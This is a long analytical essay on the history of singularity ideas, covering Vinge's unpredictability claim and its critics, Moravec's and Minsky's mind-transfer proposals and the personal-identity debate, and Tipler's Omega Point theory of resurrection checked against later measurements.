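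Vinge told Orban that when he met Moravec at the 1982 conference, Moravec said he agreed with everything except the word "singularity". Moravec thought the transition would be smooth for those who took part in it. "I intend to ride that curve," he said, "and it will be quite clear to me what's going on." Vinge accepted in 2008 that his own claim might become moot if people grew smarter along the way.

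Moravec's answer, however, is about following the change as it happens, which a person could do without having foreseen any of it. His detailed forecasts are better evidence that he rejected unpredictability. They include dates for several generations of robots and a scenario, which Vinge mentioned in 1998, in which old-style humans keep the Earth while hard competition governs everywhere else. Tipler went further and used physics to describe the end of the universe. Vinge knew this line of work, since he listed *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* among the sources for his 1993 essay. Minsky did not take a position on whether people could foresee the world after thinking machines.

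### The debate of 1998

Hanson (1998) invited 34 people, including Good, Minsky, Moravec and Tipler, to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen accepted, but none of those four did. Vinge replied to each contributor and remarked that people he talked to had usually doubted whether machines could match human minds at all. These critics mostly left that possibility unchallenged and disputed his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

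He had made his view easy for them to criticize. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, which Elon University excerpts in its collection of predictions, he said that things were "completely unknowable beyond that point".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wanted to separate unpredictability from superintelligence and very rapid progress. He asked whether there would have been a singularity if the last two came about but the future turned out to be predictable. He also saw a practical danger in claiming that nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity. If that were true, nobody could know which present actions would make that world better or worse, and there would be no point in trying to improve it.

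Bostrom thought some predictions were fairly safe. A superintelligence would probably spread into space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If many independent agents competed, economics would explain part of their behaviour. Above all, a superintelligence would shape the world to suit its values, which its makers could influence. He imagined one whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible. We could predict that it would make a great many benches, even if we had no idea how it planned to do so.

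Bostrom admitted that knowing a machine's values might not tell us much. For example, if it wanted to maximize pleasure, we might not be able to work out which arrangement of matter would do so, or imagine what living in that world would feel like. He also assumed that the makers would succeed in giving the machine the values they intended, though he allowed that a serious mistake could prevent this. That is a large exception, because after such a mistake, a forecaster who had relied on the makers' intentions would be confidently wrong.

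The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that prediction only requires us to think some futures more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would win, but it was reasonable to think him more likely to win than his opponent. Nielsen added that physics limits what any machine can do, and that people can discover such limits in advance. In 1982, physicists proved, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s, that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Vinge had suggested that any goal people could state and objectively measure would be attainable after the Singularity, but he conceded that Nielsen had found clear goals that would not be.

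Nielsen was less sure that we could say much about future social, political and economic institutions. It is also hard to judge how likely various futures are, because we can do so only for those we have thought of. In *Re: The Singularity*, a contributor to the Extropians mailing list wrote that people in 1798 couldn't predict how 1898 would turn out either, and took Vinge's worry to be that we could not even imagine the possibilities.

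Hanson disputed Vinge's claim that we would understand superhuman minds no better than a goldfish understands us. He replied that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they can't think abstractly about anything. People can, and they already have sciences of the mind that cover many kinds of thinking. They also work in groups that understand things no single member does. He expected our view of the future to become gradually less clear, as it always has, rather than end abruptly. Hal Finney, who joined the open discussion that followed, questioned whether even insects are so helpless. A butterfly knows nothing of our thoughts, but it treats a large approaching animal as a threat, and it often needs to know no more than that about a person.

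Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he was prepared to defend a mild one, that progress in a superhuman world would differ in kind from past progress and be less knowable. He also found a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible. He drew on Minsky's society of mind to imagine a creature whose self-aware part was no deeper than a person's but whose unconscious was far larger and more capable. He thought we could understand such a creature fairly well, as someone with extraordinarily good intuition.

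Hanson found it hard to object to the mild claim but questioned the timing. Most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants a billion years from now may be very difficult to imagine, but Vinge expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman machines. The mild claim is therefore remarkable only if the change is sudden, and Hanson did not think Vinge had given enough reason to expect that.

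Vinge later took a stronger view. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) told an audience interested in long-term planning that events after the Singularity were as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". This made long-term thinking impractical almost by definition, so he devoted the talk to futures without a Singularity. A year later he told Orban that he was probably more inclined than most to believe that nobody could see past the event horizon.

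### Knowing the result without the moves

The best argument for the strong claim uses chess, but its conclusion doesn't follow from its premise. Yudkowsky (2007) set it out when he described Vinge's school of thought: to know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue, and so the future after smarter-than-human minds is "absolutely unpredictable". The premise is sound, since anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play those moves and be just as strong. But a person who can't predict any of the moves can still predict who will win.

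*Vingean uncertainty* makes this precise with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a 5 per cent probability. RandomBlue picks its moves at random using your probabilities. On every turn, you assign the same probabilities to both machines' moves, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

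The difference comes from knowing that Deep Blue is trying to win. If it makes a strange move, you suspect it has seen something you missed, whereas you would assume the same move by RandomBlue was a blunder. A perfect reasoner could trace every possible continuation of the game and wouldn't need this indirect knowledge. People can't do that, so their beliefs about the result don't simply follow from their beliefs about each move.

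But chess makes the prediction unusually easy, because the programmers chose Deep Blue's goal and the rules limit what it can do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, noted that a novice who can't foresee a chess program's moves still knows that it won't overturn the board. A superhuman machine acting in the wider world would have far more options, including some that nobody had thought of.

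Sometimes we can infer a little without knowing the goal. If explorers found a giant alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently, whatever the electricity was for. Bostrom's prediction about spreading into space is similar, because more matter and energy would be useful for many purposes. We can infer much less this way about what daily life would be like, or whether people would still exist.

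An accurate prediction would not give people control either. A beginner playing Deep Blue can be almost certain before the first move that he will lose, and no move he makes can change that.

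## Living on by moving the mind into a machine

A person who can neither control superhuman machines nor keep up with them might still hope to become one, and this hope brought immortality into the discussion. Moravec raised the idea in his 1978 essay, soon after arguing that machines would design smarter machines. He had concluded that "homo sapiens will simply be outclassed", however benevolent the machines were. In space, he argued, machines could operate in raw sunlight and hard radiation, while people would be a "parasitic drag" on any society that had to support them. Societies with fewer people would grow faster, and the ratio of people to machines would approach zero.

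This did not trouble Moravec much. He reasoned that everyone dies anyway, and that people can live on only through their children and their culture. Machines would carry that culture further, and could store human minds and genes in case anyone wanted to rebuild a human community. He offered mind transfer as an extra, for "the egomaniacs among us".

Moravec thought the mind had to leave the brain because less drastic remedies would not be enough. Genetic engineers might produce cleverer people, but those people would still be made of protein, which is stable only in a narrow range of temperature and pressure. In his 1989 article, he called a genetically engineered superhuman "just a second-rate kind of robot". Surgeons might instead put a living brain into a robot body, but its intelligence would still be limited.

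### The operation

The 1978 version goes as follows:

1. A surgeon, probably a machine, numbs the patient's skull and opens it. The patient stays awake, beside a computer that is powerful enough to run a human mind but has no program.
2. The surgeon examines a clump of about 100 neurons near the surface without damaging it, and writes a program that simulates it.
3. Fine wires give the simulation the same inputs as the neurons. The surgeon and the patient check that its outputs match.
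4. The surgeon puts tiny relays between the clump and the rest of the brain. They normally pass on the clump's own signals, but when the patient presses a button they pass on the simulation's signals instead.
5. The patient presses the button, releases it and presses it again, and should notice no difference.
6. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon connects the simulation permanently and removes the clump.
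7. The surgeon repeats the process until no brain is left, then replaces the old senses and muscles with better ones.

Elsewhere in the essay, Moravec associated near-human intelligence with a nervous system of about a hundred billion neurons, or a billion such clumps. At one clump a second, the operation would take nearly 32 years.

The version in *Mind Children*, which Moravec adapted for the 1989 article, replaces the brain one layer at a time. The surgeon rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain, scans the top few millimetres and simulates them. While the patient holds the button down, electrodes in the hand replace the tissue's signals with the simulation's. The surgeon then removes the layer and repeats the process on the next, until the skull is empty and the hand rests in the brainstem. When the surgeon lifts the hand out, the old body goes into spasms and dies, and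 the patient wakes in a new one.

Pressing the button can reveal a bad simulation, but it can't show that the patient is still conscious. If the simulation sends exactly the signals the tissue would have sent, the patient will report no difference, even if their conscious experience has changed. A short test could also miss slow faults. For example, a simulation that signalled correctly but never changed with experience would pass, and the patient might later be unable to learn anything.

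Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, gave a better reason to think that consciousness would survive. He imagined replacing a brain bit by bit with parts that behave exactly like the originals. Consciousness might vanish at one replacement, fade over many or stay throughout. It seems very unlikely to vanish when a single neuron is replaced. If it faded, some people would see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that colours looked the same as ever. Chalmers therefore thought it most plausible that consciousness would stay. The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce a neuron's behaviour perfectly. It also won't persuade someone who believes that only living tissue can be conscious and accepts that people could be so wrong about their own minds. Chalmers admitted that nobody knows why brains are conscious either.

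### Backups and borrowed memories

The transferred patient could turn up a control marked "speed" to think a thousand times faster. More importantly, the program could be copied. If an accident destroyed the computer, someone could load a stored copy into another, and the patient would lose only the memories formed since the copy was made. In 1978 Moravec wrote that frequent copying could make personal death "virtually meaningless". The 1989 article says more cautiously that, with enough scattered copies, permanent death would be "highly unlikely".

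Suppose you keep three copies in different places, each with a 1 per cent chance of destruction in any year, and replace any losses every January. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year is one in a million. But identical programs have identical flaws, so a single software attack might destroy every running copy.

A copy could also travel to the Moon by radio, run on a computer there and send its new memories home. If the original stayed awake in the meantime, the two versions would have different memories of that time. Moravec expected that people would learn to merge such memories, labelling each with the body that had the experience, and that different people would then merge theirs. Nobody could hold all the world's knowledge, so people would keep swapping their own skills for better ones. "In the long run you will remember mostly other people's experiences,"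 he wrote. In 1978 he had expected a "gradual erosion of individuality" and a powerful community mind, which dolphins, elephants, whales and perhaps giant squid might join.

This undermines the reason for having the operation, because a person who transfers his mind to avoid being replaced would still gradually replace himself as his memories changed. Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, accepted this, writing that an immortal "cannot hope to survive unchanged" because competition would force everyone to adapt. He thought that in the very long run it would make no difference whether machines carried on the human heritage alone or alongside transferred people. He believed that technology could remove any fixed limit on a person's life, but not that the same individual would be recognizable after a long enough time.

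### Is the copy the same person?

The obvious objection, which Moravec stated himself, is that the operation kills the patient and creates someone else who remembers being the patient. On this view, which he called body identity, a person is a particular body, and the copy is a "self-deluded imposter" whose adventures are no comfort to the person who died.

Moravec answered with pattern identity, the view that a person is the pattern and the process going on in a head and body. "If the process is preserved, I am preserved," he wrote. "The rest is mere jelly." He tested both views on an imaginary matter transmitter, which takes a traveller apart, sends a description of every atom and has a receiver build a duplicate from local materials. According to body identity, the machine kills the traveller, whereas pattern identity holds that the traveller moves with the signal and arrives safely.

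Moravec held that if two receivers pick up the signal, both duplicates are the traveller. He compared a person to the message "I am not jelly", which remains one message however many copies of a book contain it. Unlike a printed message, though, a person changes after being copied. In his view, if someone kills one duplicate immediately after the copying, nobody has died, because the other can still do everything the traveller might have done. If the two have lived apart for a year, killing one is the murder of a unique human being.

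This answer creates a logical problem. Suppose the machine turns Clare into Ann and Beth. If Ann and Beth are both Clare, then Ann is Beth. Moravec agreed that after a year Ann and Beth are different people, so they can't both be the Clare who stepped into the machine. He could reply that survival comes in degrees, and he came close to this when he wrote that an old backup would save "most of you". But then he would have to give up the claim that the person who wakes is simply the person who went to sleep.

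Chalmers made a related point by imagining a scan that creates a digital Dave and leaves the biological Dave unharmed. Most people would say that the biological Dave keeps his friends and possessions because he is the real Dave. If the digital Dave isn't Dave while the body lives, it is hard to see how destroying the body could turn him into Dave. One reply is that a person survives as whatever continues him most closely, which is the body if it exists and the program if it doesn't. But then whether the program is Dave depends on what happens to the body. Moravec would say that both are Dave at the moment of copying. Chalmers was inclined to think that people would survive a transfer that destroyed the brain, but he was unsure enough that he would hesitate to try it.

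The slow operation can leave exactly the same program running on the same computer as an instant scan that destroys the brain. The slow one seems safer because the patient never meets a rival copy. Moravec thought there was no reason why a patient would survive a transfer that took a year but not one that took a second. Someone who believes that a person survives only through a gradual, unbroken process will disagree.

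*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that the view of identity that makes mind transfer possible also removes the usual reason for wanting it. Transhumanists, who hope to use technology to escape human limits, usually defend transfer by saying that identity is only a matter of psychological or physical patterns. But the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that personal survival matters only if identity is something more than such patterns. The objection is strong against anyone who wants to survive in the ordinary sense, but weaker against someone who mainly wants his memories and projects to continue, as Moravec's own conclusions suggest he should.

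### Minsky's replacement parts

Before he committed himself to immortality, Minsky (1984) asked in *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* whether a person duplicated inside a machine would be a genuine extension of the original or a new "person-thing" that resembled it by coincidence. The question arises naturally from Vinge's novella, in which an old woman with advancing senility writes programs to replace her failing abilities and hopes to finish before she dies. Minsky didn't choose an answer, and said that people would first have to think more carefully about what an individual is.

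Ten years later, Minsky's *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) began with worn-out bodies rather than competition from machines. The average life span had risen from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75, but the longest lives still ended near 115. He attributed this limit to natural selection, which favours animals that reproduce early and does little to prolong their lives once their young can manage alone. The Mediterranean octopus stops eating after it spawns and starves, but if scientists remove a certain gland, it keeps eating and lives twice as long.

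Minsky thought that curing every disease would not be enough, because cells make random chemical mistakes in too many different ways for simple repair mechanisms to correct them all. To repair larger defects, a body would need a catalogue of which cells belong where. Many computers keep spare copies of their most important programs for a similar purpose, but no animal has such a catalogue.

Minsky expected surgeons to replace the other organs eventually, but saw that swapping one brain for another would destroy the knowledge and processes that "constitute your identity". This is close to Moravec's pattern view, though Minsky didn't argue for it. The brain would have to change piece by piece instead. Surgeons might first add new tissue, which the rest of the brain could retrain, and then connect electronic accessories through the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the brain's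 two halves. In the end they would replace every part, and people would be free to choose how long to live, "with the option of immortality".

Minsky thought a working copy could leave out most of the brain's fine detail and reproduce only each part's important effects on the others. He relied on nanotechnology, building objects atom by atom, to make the parts. A million machines, each producing a thousand parts a second, could make a trillion parts in about 17 minutes. By his figure the brain has a hundred trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, so making that many parts would take a little over a day. Finding out what to build is harder, since he also said engineers would need to know how each synapse responds to hormones and other chemicals.

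Minsky wanted greater mental capacity as well as longer life. He wrote that even the best prodigies learn no more than twice as fast as other people, and that a brain that lived long enough would reach its limits. When he presented his ideas to several audiences, at least three quarters of the people seemed to feel that lives were already too long, and asked whether they would get bored or outlive their friends. His scientist friends said they could use many centuries. He took more seriously the worry that the old must die so that the young can clear away worn-out ideas. He replied that if our species is near its intellectual limits, the young will be cut off from larger ideas too. His evidence for such limits was weak. He asked whether Einstein was a better scientist than Archimedes, but science can advance enormously without producing better scientists.

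Minsky answered yes to the question in his title, "but they will be our children". He disliked dividing the future into "us" and "them", and he used Moravec's word "mind-children" for minds that engineers might design to think a million times faster than ours. The division matters for immortality, however, because parents die even when their children flourish. Only people who had their own brains replaced could hope to live on. Minsky believed in immortality, since he claimed that these people could do so.

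### Vinge's tape loop

In 1993 Vinge asked what people would want if the Singularity went as well as possible. He answered that they would become their own successors, and that those who preferred to stay as they were would be treated kindly. Immortality would then be achievable, or at least "a lifetime as long as we can make the universe survive". He cited Barrow and Tipler on that last point, though not Tipler's later and much bolder claim that computers will bring back the dead. Vinge was describing the best case rather than making a forecast, and he also considered human extinction in the same paper.

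Vinge thought that even in the best case, a mind that stayed at the same capacity would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person" after a few thousand years. If it kept growing instead, it would eventually have little fellow feeling with the person it used to be.

Vinge made the point more personally in the 1995 *Wired* interview, which appears in full in Kelly (2010), *Singular Visionary*. He said that his dream was "to be a whole lot smarter and live forever". But he added that someone who became a billion times greater would resemble his old self about as much as an adult resembles a fertilized egg, which was "beginning to sound like death again". When Kelly objected that it sounded like birth, Vinge agreed but said that it would still be the end of Kevin Kelly. He compared a person to a thimbleful of indigo dye, which turns a bathtub quite blue and leaves a visible trace in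 a swimming pool but would be lost in the Atlantic.

Vinge gave no calculation for the tape loop, and figures in Minsky's essay suggest that storage would not run out so soon. In experiments reviewed by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, people retained at most about two bits of information a second. At twelve hours a day, that comes to about three billion bits in a century. If each of the brain's hundred trillion synapses held one bit, filling them would take about three million years. The brain probably stores each memory in several places, but even a hundredfold duplication would leave room for 30,000 years of memories. A person with plenty of free memory could still run out of new things to think, though, and Vinge had more than storage in mind when he told Kelly that people lack the "depth" to make use of 10,000 years.

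A transferred mind would face this problem sooner, because at Moravec's thousandfold speed it would experience 10,000 years in ten calendar years. Moravec expected the owner to postpone boredom by editing the program, and then to enlarge its memory. That growth would break the loop but lead to the other half of Vinge's dilemma.

The dye comparison makes growth sound worse than it need be. Diluted dye gets fainter, but a growing mind could keep its old memories intact and add to them. Vinge himself wrote that the later being would be "everything the original was, but so much vastly more". Few adults think the child they once were has died, although they share few of that child's interests. Moravec and Vinge largely agreed about what would happen to an immortal mind, but Moravec thought people should welcome the change, while Vinge was unsure it counted as survival.

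### What mind transfer depends on

Good and Solomonoff did not connect intelligent machines with personal immortality. In 1962 Good warned of overpopulation "owing to the elimination of disease", and thought that the machines would need to help solve it. Eliminating disease would not make people immortal, however, because they would still grow old and have accidents. Solomonoff noted that the first very intelligent machine would be expensive to train but the next would be cheap, because engineers could quickly copy one machine's memory into another. He mentioned this advantage only for machines, while Moravec wanted it for people.

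Their arguments don't depend on immortality, since machines could improve themselves explosively even if nobody knew how to scan a brain. Mind transfer requires instruments that can read a brain in enough detail, a good theory of what neurons do and a computer that can run the result. Human engineers could develop all three over five hundred years without an intelligence explosion, or any machine ever designing a better one. Chalmers's *The Singularity* first asks whether an intelligence explosion will happen, then treats uploading as a separate question about people's place afterwards.

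Mind transfer has its strongest link with human-level machines. A computer that runs a person's mind can do whatever that person's mind could do, so successful mind transfer would produce a human-level machine. But engineers could build such a machine without learning how to copy a person's mind.

The speed of progress matters mainly to people who want their own minds transferred. If machines speed up research, mind transfer might arrive in time for readers of Moravec's essay, or for people who, like Kurzweil, hope to live until the technology exists. If progress is slow, only their distant descendants will benefit.

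Mind transfer might also lead to self-improvement. Moravec expected transferred people to examine, modify and extend their own programs. But a surgeon who copied a brain clump by clump could produce a working mind without understanding how the whole worked, and the transferred person might understand it no better. As Minsky observed, nobody seems to have learned much about the mind's underlying programs by looking inward.

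## Tipler's Omega Point and the resurrection of the dead

Tipler (1994) extended the promise of immortality to people who have already died, whom mind transfer cannot help. *The Physics of Immortality* argues that computers at the end of the universe will bring back every human being who ever lived and give them endless life. Tipler and Barrow had published an earlier version of the theory in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*. Tipler identified the Omega Point with God because life there would fill all of space, control all matter and know everything. He had begun his career as an atheist, and he said the logic of his own branch of physics had forced him to this conclusion.

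The theory depends on two unusual definitions. Tipler defines a person as a computer program that can pass the Turing test, and life as any information that natural selection preserves. He and Barrow had already accepted in 1986 that this definition of life includes cars, since cars reproduce in factories with human help and compete for buyers. The definitions matter because the end of the universe will be far too hot for human bodies, but on Tipler's view life survives if machines do.

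Tipler also assumed that life will go on forever and called this the Eternal Life Postulate. His first reason was that the alternative is ugly and that beautiful postulates are more likely to be correct. He then worked out what the universe must be like if the postulate is true. Later in the book he tried to prove it, arguing that a universe exists physically only while it contains observers. If life died out in one history of the universe, that history would stop existing, and another with altered laws of physics would continue in its place. This argument is odd because Tipler claimed to rely only on the known laws, yet it lets those laws change whenever survival requires it.

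### From a 100-gram probe to the end of time

The argument has six steps:

1. People launch a self-reproducing probe. Its descendants spread life through the Galaxy in about 600,000 years, and eventually through the whole universe.
2. The universe stops expanding and starts to collapse.
3. Life steers the collapse so that the universe shrinks at different rates in different directions.
4. The uneven collapse creates differences in temperature, which supply energy.
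5. This energy grows without limit, so computers carry out infinitely many operations before the end, and the minds running on them experience endless life.
6. Simulating everyone who ever lived eventually takes a negligible share of the computers' capacity, and they do it.

The first probe would carry 100 grams of machinery with human-level intelligence. Tipler calculated that this mass could store a simulated city of 10,000 people. A laser would push the probe's sail to nine tenths of the speed of light, and he estimated the cost at about $260 billion. The probes would have plenty of time because, by his figures, the universe will expand for at least another 50 quadrillion years and then take about as long to collapse. His singularity comes at the end of that collapse, when density and temperature become infinite and time stops.

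Life could steer the collapse of the universe because the collapse is chaotic, so tiny changes grow into enormous ones. Tipler claimed that a butterfly flying one metre can move the Earth to the other side of the Sun in 500 million years. A rough calculation supports this. If the butterfly weighs a gram, its recoil shifts the Earth by about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ metres. An error in the Earth's position along its orbit doubles every 3.5 million years, so after 130 doublings, or 455 million years, the shift is roughly as large as the orbit.

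But a second butterfly could cancel the effect of the first, so life has to push the same way everywhere. Light will have crossed the universe only once by the time life must start pushing, which leaves no time to agree on a plan. Tipler expected the collapse to begin unevenly in the same directions everywhere, and living things to exaggerate whatever unevenness they saw. When Prisco (2002) asked why they would all cooperate, Tipler answered that they would die if they didn't. But a shared interest doesn't guarantee cooperation, since nations go to war despite their shared interest in avoiding it.

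The energy is available because radiation heats up when the space containing it shrinks. If the universe shrinks in one direction and stays the same size in the other two, the sky is hotter in the shrinking direction. Life can get energy from that temperature difference, just as plants on Earth get it from the difference between the hot Sun and the cold sky.

Life must also steer the collapse so that all parts of the universe stay in contact. In most collapsing universes, distant regions lose the ability to exchange signals, so a mind spread across them would break into separate parts. Tipler proposed flattening the universe in one direction until light could travel all the way round it, which requires shrinking by a factor of about 70, then doing the same in the other two directions, and repeating the cycle infinitely many times. Every region could then signal to every other until the end.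 Under the physicist Roger Penrose's definition, histories that stay in contact this way all end at a single point, which gave the Omega Point its name. Tipler needed life to cause these collapses deliberately because they are so unlikely to happen by chance. The physicist Charles Misner had proposed a similar series for the beginning of the universe but abandoned the idea for that reason.

### Endless life in one second

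As with the doublings in a finite-time blow-up, infinitely many operations fit into a finite time if each takes half as long as the last. If the universe has one second left, their times can add up to

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1.

After *n* operations, 1/2ⁿ of a second remains, so there is always time for another. A mind that had one thought per operation would never have a last thought, even though a clock would measure only a second. Tipler held that how long a living thing exists should be measured by the number of thoughts it has.

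Storing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which is proportional to the temperature. If the temperature doubles with every operation, the energy needed for each one grows as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the total is infinite. In a universe that expanded and cooled forever, the energy per operation could instead shrink like the fractions above, and a finite supply would be enough. The physicist Freeman Dyson had hoped that life might survive this way, but Tipler objected that the parts of any such living thing would drift too far apart to communicate.

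Tipler required infinite memory as well as infinite energy. A computer with fixed memory has a limited number of possible states, so it must eventually return to an earlier one, and without new input it will then repeat itself forever. This is the tape loop Vinge described, but Tipler's minds can escape it because their storage grows without limit.

### What the measurements showed

Tipler deserves credit for publishing predictions that experiments could contradict. The masses in the table are in GeV, a unit of energy that particle physicists use for mass. A proton has a mass of a little under 1 GeV.

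| Quantity | Tipler's prediction in 1994 | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Fate of the universe | Collapse | Expansion is accelerating |
| Rate of expansion, in km/s per megaparsec | 45 or less | About 70 |
| Mass of the top quark | 185 ± 20 GeV | About 173 GeV |
| Mass of the Higgs boson | 220 ± 20 GeV | About 125 GeV |

The particle masses come from a late stage of Tipler's scenario, when the collapsing universe is heating up. Life then has to move out of molecules and into something that can survive higher temperatures, and the collapse has to slow down while it does so. Tipler thought the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, could make this possible, and that it would work best if the Higgs boson was as heavy as it could be without making the present universe unstable.

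The top quark's mass fell inside Tipler's predicted range, but this is weak support. By his own account, indirect evidence already put the mass below 200 GeV, and experiments in progress would soon have found the quark if its mass was under about 110 GeV. His range covered more than a third of the interval between those limits. His prediction for the Higgs boson clearly failed. In 2002 he lowered his estimate of its mass to 190 ± 20 GeV, and ten years later physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found the particle 65 GeV below that estimate.

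The accelerating expansion of the universe is a far more serious problem for the theory. In 1998 two teams of astronomers, using exploding stars to measure distances, found that the expansion is speeding up. Tipler told Prisco that the evidence was very strong and that he had overlooked the possibility. He conceded that his predicted rate of expansion was wrong, and that acceleration would refute the theory if it continued forever. But he argued that life would stop it. On his account, ordinary matter leaves some of the repulsive energy in space uncancelled. As life spread, it would convert matter into energy for fuel, which would cancel the remaining repulsion and let the universe collapse.

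In the 1994 theory, gravity caused the collapse and life only steered it. Now life has to cause the collapse as well, and the universe's accelerating expansion makes that harder by carrying distant galaxies away until no probe from here can ever reach them. Unless something already lives in those galaxies, nobody will be there to burn their matter. An early collapse might not help either. When Prisco raised the cosmologist Andrei Linde's idea that the universe could collapse within 10 to 20 billion years, Tipler replied that steering the collapse would probably not work under Linde's laws.

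George Ellis, a South African cosmologist whom Tipler thanks in the book, reviewed it for *Nature* in 1994 and called it "a masterpiece of pseudoscience". Ellis had written a standard work on the large-scale structure of spacetime with Stephen Hawking. Tipler told Prisco that much of the criticism from his critics in general consisted of insults and was no use to him, but that technical objections had improved the theory. One improvement was a claim that the background radiation left over from the early universe, which astronomers measure at nearly three degrees above absolute zero, is really at absolute zero. He said an experiment costing a few thousand dollars could test this, and asked for volunteers. The label "pseudoscience" seems unfair to the book's predictions, but it is harder to reject for a theory that gains new physics each time a measurement goes against it.

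### The near future

Tipler's plan needs human-level machines because a probe light-years from home has to make its own decisions. In his 1994 book, Tipler put the brain's power at 10 trillion operations a second, the same as Moravec's figure, and used Moravec's price trend to predict that personal computers would match it by 2030. He expected machines at least as intelligent as people at about the same time. Elsewhere in the book he was much less definite, writing that computers would reach the human level "probably within a century, certainly within a thousand years".

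He doesn't seem to have expected a sudden change when they did. To argue that a $250 billion probe would one day be affordable, he noted that the average person had become about twenty times richer over the previous 150 years, measured against the cost of materials. He then extended the trend for another four hundred years, after which the probe would seem as cheap as an $80 million one does today. Someone who expected an intelligence explosion in about 2030 would be unlikely to assume that the trend would continue smoothly past that date.

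Unlike Moravec, Tipler did not think superior machines would push people aside. He appealed to the economic theory of comparative advantage, according to which two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The theory is sound, but it doesn't imply that the weaker party will earn enough to live on.

Tipler comes closest to self-improvement when he describes our successors. He thought endless progress required our species to die out, because human brains can hold only so much. Our heirs would be another species, probably information-processing machines, "and their heirs yet another, ad infinitum". Each would have to be more capable than the last, and eventually no humans would be left to design them. But Tipler doesn't explain in this passage how one species gives rise to the next, and growing intelligence doesn't speed up the process as it does in Good's argument.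 Tipler's minds keep growing because they would otherwise run out of new thoughts.

Tipler and Vinge reached opposite conclusions about whether the future can be predicted. Vinge thought superhuman minds would prevent us from seeing ahead. Tipler argued that intelligent life makes it possible to calculate the distant future of the universe, which chaos would otherwise prevent. He reasoned that life can survive only by forcing the universe into one of a very few futures. His forecast assumes that life succeeds, and it covers only the shape of the universe and the energy available in it, not what superhuman minds will think.

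Tipler's later statements brought him a little closer to the technological singularity. He told Prisco that he expected AIs or human downloads "some time this century", a vaguer date than 2030. He also said humanity was so close to colonizing space that the laws of physics would prevent it from dying out first. By 2015 he was writing that AIs would save us all. Machines and transferred minds had become more prominent in his account of the near future, but both were already in the 1994 book, and neither requires an intelligence explosion.

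### How to bring back the dead

Tipler described two ways for the computers to obtain the pattern of a dead person. They could reconstruct it from light and other traces of the past, or they could simulate every possible human being, which would include everyone who ever lived. Quantum physics limits how much information a given mass in a given space can hold. For a human body the limit is about 3 × 10⁴⁵ bits, so a person could be in at most about 10 to the power 10⁴⁵ states. Because this number is finite, computers with unlimited capacity could simulate every one of these states.

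To be safe, the computers might have to simulate every possible version of the visible universe as well. Tipler estimated that this would take 10 to the power 10¹²³ bits. Since he expected storage to grow roughly in inverse proportion to the time remaining, the simulation would become possible only when the time left was a fraction of a second so small that writing it as a decimal takes about 10¹²³ zeros. He thought a less exact copy would be good enough, in which case resurrection could come much earlier.

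The computers would also need a reason to resurrect the dead. Tipler thought they would want to know everything about the past, and that kindness would take almost none of their resources. He cited game theory research which found that cooperation benefits players who expect to meet again. But those players can reward and punish one another, and Tipler admitted that the resurrected could neither give anything in return for their immortality nor enforce it, so they would depend on what he called grace.

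The philosopher Antony Flew objected that a replica is not the original, and that punishing it for the original's sins would be as unfair as punishing one twin for what the other did. Tipler answered with an experiment on gases. Mixing a cubic metre of oxygen with a cubic metre of carbon dioxide can in principle light a 40-watt bulb for an hour. Mixing two containers of oxygen can't light the bulb, because their molecules are indistinguishable. He concluded that two things in the same quantum state are the same thing, and that this applies to people. The experiment doesn't show that indistinguishable things are one thing, since two containers of oxygen still hold twice as many molecules as one.

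### Moravec, Tipler and Kurzweil compared

Moravec had also written about resurrection in *Mind Children*, and Tipler credited him and the philosopher Robert Nozick with discovering the mechanism independently. Steinhart (2012), in *Digital Theology*, compared Moravec and Tipler with Kurzweil, who has said that he will use technology to bring back his dead father. All three reject the idea of an immaterial soul and hold some version of Moravec's pattern view. Steinhart distinguished four routes to immortality in this literature:

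| Route | Source of the pattern | Supporters | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind transfer | A living person's brain | Moravec, Kurzweil | The result may be only a copy |
| Archaeological resurrection | Traces that the dead left behind | Moravec, Tipler | The traces scatter |
| Brute-force resurrection | A list of all possible people | Tipler | Nothing connects the new person to the old one |
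| Promotion to a higher world | Records kept by whoever is simulating our universe | Moravec | We may not be living in a simulation |

Steinhart thought archaeological resurrection would fail because the traces people leave are scattered. The fine structure of a brain decays within minutes of death, most people's genomes no longer exist intact, and diaries and medical records contain far too little information to replace them. He noted that Tipler concedes this, which leaves only brute force.

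Brute force avoids the problem by using no information about the dead person, and Steinhart objected that this is why it isn't resurrection. The computer would make the same simulated person whether or not the original had ever lived. Moravec's theory of identity can't simply be carried over to this case, because his patient's pattern passes from the brain into the machine, whereas Tipler's computer arrives at the pattern by working through a list.

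Tipler's computers would recreate your grandmother by simulating every possible person. They would therefore also produce vast numbers of women who remember lives that nobody in our history lived. Some would differ from her only in their memory of one invented day, and no one could tell which woman was your grandmother. Tipler replied that on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which he accepts, all of these people exist anyway in other branches of reality. That may justify creating them, but it doesn't help anyone identify your grandmother among them.

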